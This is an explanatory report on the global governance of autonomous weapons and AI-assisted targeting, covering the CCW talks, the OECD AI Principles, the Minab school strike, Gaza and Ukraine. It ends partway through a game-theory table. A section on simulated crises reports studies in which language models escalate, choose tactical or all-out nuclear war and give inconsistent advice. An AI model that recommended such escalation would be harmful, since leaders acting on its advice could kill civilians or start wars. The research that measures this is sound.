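# Global governance of autonomous weapons and the OECD's work on severe AI risks

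## Autonomous weapons, arms treaties and the OECD

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Landmines fit this definition, as do the naval guns that have defended warships against missiles since around 1980. An official of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and safeguards the laws of war, warned in August 2026 that armed forces are now using such weapons in more kinds of places, which raises the risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026).

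States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The major military powers deal with weapons of this kind through the CCW, but they have not been able to agree there on rules for autonomous ones. Over much the same period, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on a set of AI principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD does not govern weapons, however, so neither institution has rules covering the most dangerous military uses of AI.

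### What makes a weapon autonomous

There is no definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that all states accept, according to *What are LAWS?* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but the working definitions are similar. A US Department of Defense directive, quoted in Sari (2026), covers any system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the ICRC's wording is almost identical. In military usage, engaging a target means applying force to it. The diplomats in Geneva added "identify" before "select" in their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and states have argued at length over whether it belongs there.

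The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the system on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar echo. The system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and fires when they match. The person who activated it therefore does not choose the particular thing it hits, and usually does not know exactly when or where the strike will come.

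An autonomous weapon does not need AI. A landmine has a sensor and a very crude target profile, which is anything heavy enough to press the trigger. Machine learning lets engineers derive a weapon's behaviour from data instead of writing out each rule, and in some designs that behaviour can keep changing after activation. This makes the weapon more flexible but also harder for its user to predict.

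The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, is an example of an autonomous weapon. It entered service in 1980 and, as Sari describes it, searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. A sailor can normally step in and stop it. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time. A supervised weapon like the Phalanx still counts as autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval.

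A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is not an autonomous weapon, because a crew at a ground station chooses the target and releases the missile. The aircraft may fly itself for hours on autopilot, but the ICRC's distinction depends on whether human operators select the targets and fire. A missile that homes in on a target a person has already chosen is also not autonomous in this sense.

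A weapon is classed as autonomous because of how it operates, so the same airframe can be autonomous or not. Loitering munitions, often called kamikaze drones, carry a built-in warhead and circle over an area until there is something to attack. An operator on the ground finds the target for some of these munitions, while UNODA notes that automated sensors do so for others. An observer might not be able to tell the two apart from the outside, which will matter a good deal to anyone trying to enforce a rule.

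A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person who then decides. UNODA's simple example is a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects in the field of view but cannot act on them. More elaborate versions recommend targets, and armed forces have used such tools in Gaza and Ukraine, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions*. Because a person decides whether to strike, these systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC leaves them out of its legal analysis of such weapons. The ICRC's own *Frequently asked questions* lists them separately among the organisation's main worries about military AI, partly because people may rely too heavily on the software's output. An officer might, for example, formally make the decision but approve a recommended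 target after only a few seconds' glance.

Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether autonomous weapons make decisions. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, tells diplomats that these weapons use algorithms to decide independently to take a life. The ICRC also wants a treaty but avoids saying that the machine decides, because that would make it unclear who is legally responsible for an unlawful killing. In its view, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and the machine then performs technical tasks.

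### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. It leaves aside whether a war is justified and governs how the parties fight it. It covers new weapons as well as old ones, and the CCW's member states reaffirmed in 2019 that it covers autonomous weapons, although (landmines apart) its treaties never mention them. Three of its duties come up again and again in the debate:

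- **Distinction** requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions** oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

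Each duty requires a judgement about a particular situation, and autonomy makes that judgement come earlier. Someone firing a rifle can look at the target just before pulling the trigger, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge when activating it, which may be hours before it strikes. The ICRC concludes that a commander must assess beforehand every strike the weapon might carry out, throughout the area and time in which it is active.

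Distinction is manageable with a ship's gun on the open sea, because an incoming missile is a military objective and remains one. But a house can stop being a military objective within hours if the fighters occupying it leave. Wounded or surrendering soldiers gain legal protection immediately, and civilians lose theirs only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC therefore considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons against people in a way that respects distinction.

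States in the Geneva talks agree that the law applies to autonomous weapons and that responsibility stays with humans, but they disagree about what the law demands. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that Austria and Pakistan agree with the ICRC that the law already implies a requirement of human control and judgement. The United States regards control and judgement as useful guidance for obeying the law but denies that they are existing legal requirements.

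### Binding instruments and soft law

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties only for the states that join it. For example, the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines does not bind the United States, Russia or China, because they have not joined it. A government usually joins a treaty by signing and then ratifying it, which means obtaining any approval its constitution requires and depositing a formal document. A state that did not sign in time can accede later, with the same legal effect.

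A state that breaks a treaty it has joined violates international law. It must stop the violation and make reparation to the other parties for the damage. They can protest, impose sanctions, or go to an international court if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. Individuals who commit serious violations of humanitarian law can be tried for war crimes. No international police force enforces these rules, and a powerful state can refuse to comply for a long time. But because the law defines its conduct as a violation, the state has to defend itself by denying the facts or disputing how the law applies.

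Soft law consists of principles, declarations and recommendations that states endorse without legal obligation. A government can generally sign up by political decision, without ratification. If it later ignores the text, it has broken no law, and other states can do little more than criticise it or ask it to explain itself. Soft law can move faster than most treaties, and the OECD's members revised their AI standard twice within five years of adopting it. But governments are most likely to abandon a soft commitment when they see a large benefit in doing so, and in war that benefit may be survival.

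### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW, which opened for signature in April 1981, restricts or bans particular weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. That membership is the main argument for holding the talks under the CCW.

UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the treaty's general rules of operation are in a framework convention, while its prohibitions and limits are in separate protocols. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties can negotiate new protocols, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

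A state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may accept others at any time, according to UNODA's *Action to Promote the Universality of the Convention*. Obligations therefore vary between parties. In March 2025, 121 of the 128 parties had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments, 111 had accepted the one on blinding lasers, and 99 had accepted the one on explosive remnants of war. Only 88 had accepted a 2001 amendment that extends the Convention and its protocols to civil wars.

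The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any participating state formally objects. A reluctant state can block a protocol or, since protocols are optional, let it pass and decline to join. A government that expects never to accept a ban on autonomous weapons can therefore still prevent willing states from adopting one within the CCW.

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to the treaty's parties, has done the detailed work of discussing and drafting text on autonomous weapons. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that the group reached consensus in September 2026 on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The parties hold a conference every five years to review the treaty. The legal news service Jurist reported that at the November 2026 conference, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate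 a binding treaty, and that the parties gave the group two more years to draft an instrument whose legal status they left open.

### The OECD

The OECD is an economic organisation of 38 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Israel and most of the European Union. China and Russia are not members. OECD staff collect data and analyse policy, and officials from member governments meet in committees to compare what each country is doing. Much of the organisation's influence comes from peer pressure, because a government whose record is compared with those of its peers has a reason to improve it, or at least explain it.

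The OECD can also make law. Its members have developed around 460 legal instruments since 1961, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A Decision of the OECD's governing Council binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation is soft law that expresses a political commitment, and the countries that sign up, known as Adherents, are expected to do their best to carry it out. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere.

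The Council chose a Recommendation for AI and adopted it in May 2019. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for government policy, together known as the OECD AI Principles. Adherents that fall short face no penalty. A committee of officials reports to the Council on implementation from time to time, which is about as close as the arrangement comes to enforcement.

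The two institutions also classify the technology differently, so a rule written for one category will miss part of the other. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. On a natural reading, that definition covers software that ranks targets for an officer, even though such software is not an autonomous weapon. A landmine is an autonomous weapon, but it can hardly be an AI system because it infers nothing.

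Neither definition sorts systems by how much harm they can do, as the phrase "severe application" does. A severe application is a use of AI whose failure or misuse could kill many people, cause unlawful killing or set off a wider war. An AI-guided weapon that searches for human targets in a city would qualify. So could target-ranking software, even with a human approving each strike, if its errors led to attacks on civilians. The phrase is a plain description with no legal standing at the OECD, and the AI Recommendation does not use it. The OECD classes its legal instruments by form, as Decisions, Recommendations, outcome documents of meetings, international agreements, and other arrangements and understandings.

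## How AI in targeting can cause severe harm

Most AI that armed forces now use in targeting is decision support, so a person still approves each strike. Commanders rely on that approval to catch mistakes, but a mistake made early in the process usually looks like ordinary intelligence to the reviewer. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake could lead directly to an attack.

### From sensor data to a strike

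The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the American military, has the fullest public description of any targeting system. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. No staff could look through all of this data. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's own imagery.

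Computer-vision models first classify objects into categories such as "vehicle" and mark possible targets with yellow boxes on the user's screen. A person then nominates some of the marked objects for attack, and Maven can also suggest targets. Analysts, military lawyers and commanders review the nominations. After approval, the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors.

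Targeting fixed sites is slower because planners choose them long in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a US target list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

Old data is a particular danger for target lists. A database entry describes a place as it was when the entry was written, and a better sensor will not lead to a correction unless someone compares the entry with the sensor's data.

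Classifiers also fail when conditions differ from their training data. A model that learned to recognise tanks from clear desert footage may miss them in snow, or detect tanks that aren't there. Military Times reported 2024 figures in which Maven was accurate about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. CSIS says the system has improved a great deal since. The drop in bad conditions is still more worrying than the overall figure, because an army cannot limit its fighting to the conditions a system was trained for.

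An enemy can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions, using camouflage to hide the features a classifier relies on or decoys to imitate them. Some deception shifts the danger onto other people. A fighter who suspects that analysts are tracking his phone can give it to a relative, whose movements the analysts then mistake for his.

The reviewer should catch all of this, but people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. If the last fifty suggestions were right, checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and rejecting it probably takes more explaining than approving it. The workload makes this worse. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. MyJoyOnline quotes Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University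 of London as saying that prioritising speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Maven, told Albergotti that he sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can be right about nearly everyone it examines and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, an army tracks 100,000 people in a city, 200 of whom are lawful targets. Its classifier flags 90% of the targets and 1% of everyone else. A reviewer then rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones.

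| Stage | Lawful targets | Other people | Share who are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tracked | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% |
| After the classifier | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| After the reviewer | 171 | 200 | 46% |

The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because the 1% error rate applies to such a large group. The reviewer removes most of the wrong flags, but more than half of the people on the approved list are still not lawful targets.

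The general formula is:

share correct = (p × s × a) / (p × s × a + (1 − p) × f × b)

Here p is the share of lawful targets among everyone tracked, s is the share of those targets the classifier finds, and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. The reviewer's approval rate is a for correct flags and b for wrong ones. Without a review, both rates are 1. In the example, p is 0.002, s is 0.9, f is 0.01, a is 0.95 and b is 0.2.

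The result depends heavily on p. If half of the tracked objects were lawful targets, as might be the case for vehicles in and around a known armoured column, the same classifier would be right 99% of the time before anyone reviewed its output. Good results against tanks in open country are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would find a few hundred fighters among civilians.

It also depends on how independent the reviewer is. To make the approved list 90% correct, the reviewer in the example would have to reject 98% of the wrong flags and approve 95% of the correct ones. A reviewer who approves by habit, rejecting only 20% of the wrong flags and 1% of the correct ones, would raise the correct share of the list from 15% to just 18%. A careful reviewer may do no better if the screen shows only the evidence that misled the classifier. Review also takes time, and one person would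 need 196 hours to check all 1,178 flags at ten minutes each, compared with less than seven hours at twenty seconds each.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. One strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media have reported higher totals.

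The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but it had not looked like part of a base for about ten years. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite imagery carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces a December 2025 image that shows people in front of the walled-off building.

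In July 2026, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to demand its investigation of the strike. According to press reports summarised in their letter, at least one American analyst recorded in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site in later years, but nobody updated the database.

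The targeting platform displayed warnings that the intelligence was old and needed re-verifying. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, explains that when targeting data is older, intelligence officers should use newer imagery or data to update and verify the target.

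Accounts conflict on AI's role in the strike. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the failures included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, compressed timelines and the outdated intelligence, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he thinks AI helped with the targeting but a person made the decision.

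Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built the target list. A Ukrainian drone developer with no inside knowledge of the strike similarly told Military Times that the missile almost certainly flew to coordinates someone had given it.

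These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong database entry, moving a school from an old list to an approved strike before anyone checks it. Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause, since even those who defend the software accept it. The reports of ignored warnings and the claim of over-reliance on AI both rest on anonymous sources, and the over-reliance claim is also harder to test without the Pentagon's findings. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the strike, but it adds little evidence because an AI wrote the summary from press coverage, and the OECD does not present it as its own view.

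### Gaza and Ukraine

The evidence from Gaza mostly concerns decision support. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely a person was to be a militant. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If the sample was representative, around 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to verify their figures.

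A smaller case from 2025 shows how a reviewer can catch an error. In an Associated Press report on Israel's use of American AI models (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described finding a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" attached to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. It listed about 1,000 students taking an exam. The officer said he caught the mistake before it led to wrongful targeting.

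In Ukraine, software carries out part of some drone attacks. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a CSIS study of Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because the drones no longer depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If a pilot picks the target before the software takes over, the drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined here. Bondar wrote that Ukraine was still working towards fully autonomous warfare.

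There is less evidence of weapons that choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, had software that could search for and select targets independently. The agency belongs to one of the warring parties, and it described the drone's capabilities without establishing that the drone chose the target in any particular attack, which would be hard to tell from the wreckage. The documented civilian harm from AI in targeting therefore mainly involves decision-support systems, which a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover.

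### Whether AI can spare civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that better sensing and more precise weapons should reduce civilian deaths. People make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Software does not tire or panic, and it can compare far more images than an analyst can.

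The best argument on this side comes from Minab. Albergotti points out that a closer look at satellite images, or simply an internet search, could have revealed the school, and that computer vision is good at spotting changes between two images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a check. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US command for the Middle East has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. In the formula, using AI to look for reasons to reject a target lowers b, the share of wrong flags that get through, whereas using it to find more targets mostly gives the reviewer more flags to check.

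There is little evidence that AI has reduced harm in war. IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports supporters' claim that Maven lowers collateral damage by telling targets apart more reliably, but the evidence it cites from Palantir's executives is the number of strikes, which doesn't show who died in them. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because people validate the AI's labels. That follows only if they have enough time to check the labels, and Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time they have for review is "exceedingly small".

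The most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on civilian harm is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of American strikes in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven's algorithms were introduced there in December 2017, and found no evidence that they had reduced it. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the increase may have had little to do with AI.

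Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was about who was inside.

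AI could increase civilian deaths even if it makes strikes more precise, because it also makes more strikes possible. If it halved the civilian deaths per strike and allowed ten times as many strikes, total deaths would rise fivefold. Albergotti's comparison of military AI to self-driving cars, which have terrible accidents but fewer of them, leaves out this increase in use, since people don't normally drive ten times as far because their car is safer.

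Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI which only copies existing tasks will repeat those mistakes faster. In his experience, militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. On this view, AI could protect civilians, but only if militaries ask for those features.

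### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Many people contribute to a strike that involves AI. Engineers build the classifier, an analyst may let the database go out of date, a reviewer approves the target and a commander orders the attack. In *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that when a machine learns its behaviour, its maker and its user may both have too little control over that behaviour to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, that the commander did not choose the target, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine. Because he held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

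The usual reply is that commanders remain legally responsible. Whoever orders an attack must still take precautions, and a commander who cannot predict what a system will do has a good reason not to use it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied the duty to take precautions to Minab and found that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no court convicts anyone. The legal duty applies less directly to engineers. MyJoyOnline reported that software suppliers say militaries decide how to use their products.

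The reply establishes who has the duty but does not ensure that anyone will be held to account. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so an officer who honestly believed that the school was a naval base may have committed none. Seven years of small failures by different people, from the 2019 note to the ignored warnings, might add up to a serious breach by the state without any individual having committed a crime. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, so it is little help if no subordinate committed one, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Part of this gap already existed in law, but AI widens it by dividing the work among more contributors and making the reasons for a recommendation harder to reconstruct.

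Missing records make the problem worse. When journalists asked about particular airstrikes, an American military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a log of what the software recommended and what the reviewer saw, nobody can work out who was at fault.

Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second city (Keaten, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The experts cannot put anyone on trial. The Pentagon can discipline its own personnel, but it is investigating its own strike. Its investigators reportedly submitted their work in April 2026, and the Pentagon had not released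 the findings by late November.

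## Why national rules may not be enough

On its own, a government can fix many of the errors behind wrongful strikes by updating its databases, logging what its software recommended and giving reviewers more time. It has much less control over how its systems interact with a rival's in a crisis, how cheap weapons spread to other states and armed groups, or whether restraint leaves it weaker than a less restrained competitor. These problems are the main reason to want international rules, and they could persist even if every army obeyed humanitarian law.

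### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose two states place autonomous weapons on either side of a disputed border. Each has tested its own weapons and programmed them to fire only in response to an attack. A patrol on one side fires warning shots. The system across the border classifies them as an attack and fires back. The first state's system detects this real attack and returns fire, before any officer has looked at a screen. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives misread warning shots as an example of how AI-powered weapons could start a conflict. Neither state could have found the problem by testing only its own weapons, because it depends on how the other's secret software reacts.

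Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. An exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. No similar authority could impose a pause on two armies, so they would have to agree on one in advance.

Decision-support systems can also speed up a crisis. The American military is working on software to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). If one side can plan a strike in minutes, an opponent that deliberates for hours may lose its forces before it decides, so it has a reason to deliberate less. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that leaders could feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully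 understand the situation. This concern rests on reasoning, since no known war has started this way.

### Language models in simulated crises

A related danger is that AI could escalate conflicts between states. Researchers have tested this by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary states. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight nations. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

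In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time. Accidents sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent was not told of the change.

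At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model picked any of the eight concession options. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, which include threats. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline.

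The rules of the game probably explain some of this, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. Payne also had no human players to compare the models with, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times by choosing from a fixed list of options, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

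The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap may come from the scoring, the deadlines, or Payne's models responding to an opponent that was also escalating.

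The larger study also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know how different the next answer might be. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. The study had no human baseline either, and its format left out ordinary diplomatic moves such as asking for more information.

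*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in the United States. The models received the same briefings and options that the students had received in four crisis exercises, none of them about nuclear war. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so escalation over time is not unique to machines. But the models matched the students' choices less often as the crises went on, with agreement falling from 25–54% to 16–33%. The comparison is also limited because students are a weak stand-in for experienced officials.

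It may be fairly easy to make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Instructing it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one model, so the result may not hold for others. A government can add such an instruction only to its own software, and it has no way of knowing whether its rival has done the same.

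These experiments are best read as evidence about the advice models give, because none of them tested a weapon. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used. A model that seems restrained in one test can recommend something very different when the wording, deadline or opponent changes.

### AI in nuclear command

Fast escalation would be most dangerous in nuclear command, the system of sensors, networks and people that detects an attack, informs the leader and transmits orders. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a leader who wants to launch before the warheads land has only minutes to decide.

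AI could make missile warning systems safer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

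It is harder to tell whether a launch is the start of a war, and sensor data may not be enough. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Agahi worries that AI may detect launches well but lack this kind of political and military context. Nuclear attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate system could produce nothing but false alarms for decades.

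AI outside the nuclear system can also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack, for instance with missiles on hidden submarines. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that autonomous systems capable of striking nuclear forces could threaten that ability. A state that expects to lose its submarines has a reason to use their missiles early. That would be true even if its rival kept a person in charge of every nuclear launch, so a national rule about launch decisions would not remove the danger.

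The United States does not seem to be rushing to put AI into nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that this use is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to others such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work continues on protecting nuclear command from cyberattacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more worried, warning in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration has begun without the necessary safeguards. Both could be right, since even slow integration can outpace the safeguards.

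Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Those statements do not guarantee that the humans in control will be well informed. Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their cognitive blind spots. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between states to turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

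### Weapons that spread

Few states can produce the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon, but the components of a small autonomous drone (an airframe, a camera, a processor and software) all have civilian versions. The software may be hard to develop, but it costs almost nothing to copy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, which makes civilian advances easy to repurpose for military use.

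Their list of military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities has examples from nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Iran, Turkey, Ukraine, Estonia and India. The list is not a count of autonomous weapons, because it also includes decision-support systems and some systems that were still in development. But it suggests that if one country banned exports, many buyers would turn to another supplier.

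Armed groups already use drones. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from modified commercial models during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Those drones depended on a pilot's radio signal, so jamming could stop them. Software that finds targets without a radio link would remove that defence, and a group that obtained the software would not need to train skilled pilots.

An agreement among the main producers would slow the spread of autonomous weapons more than separate national bans could. But it would not by itself stop armed groups from building drones out of civilian parts, or recover software that had already leaked. Escalation between states is therefore a stronger argument for a treaty than proliferation, because the states operating the weapons would also be parties to the treaty.

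### When restraint is costly

Competition can lead two states to deploy weapons that both would prefer to do without. In a simple game that shows how, each state either holds back or deploys an autonomous weapon, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the state choosing.

| This state's choice | Other state holds back | Other state deploys |
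|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
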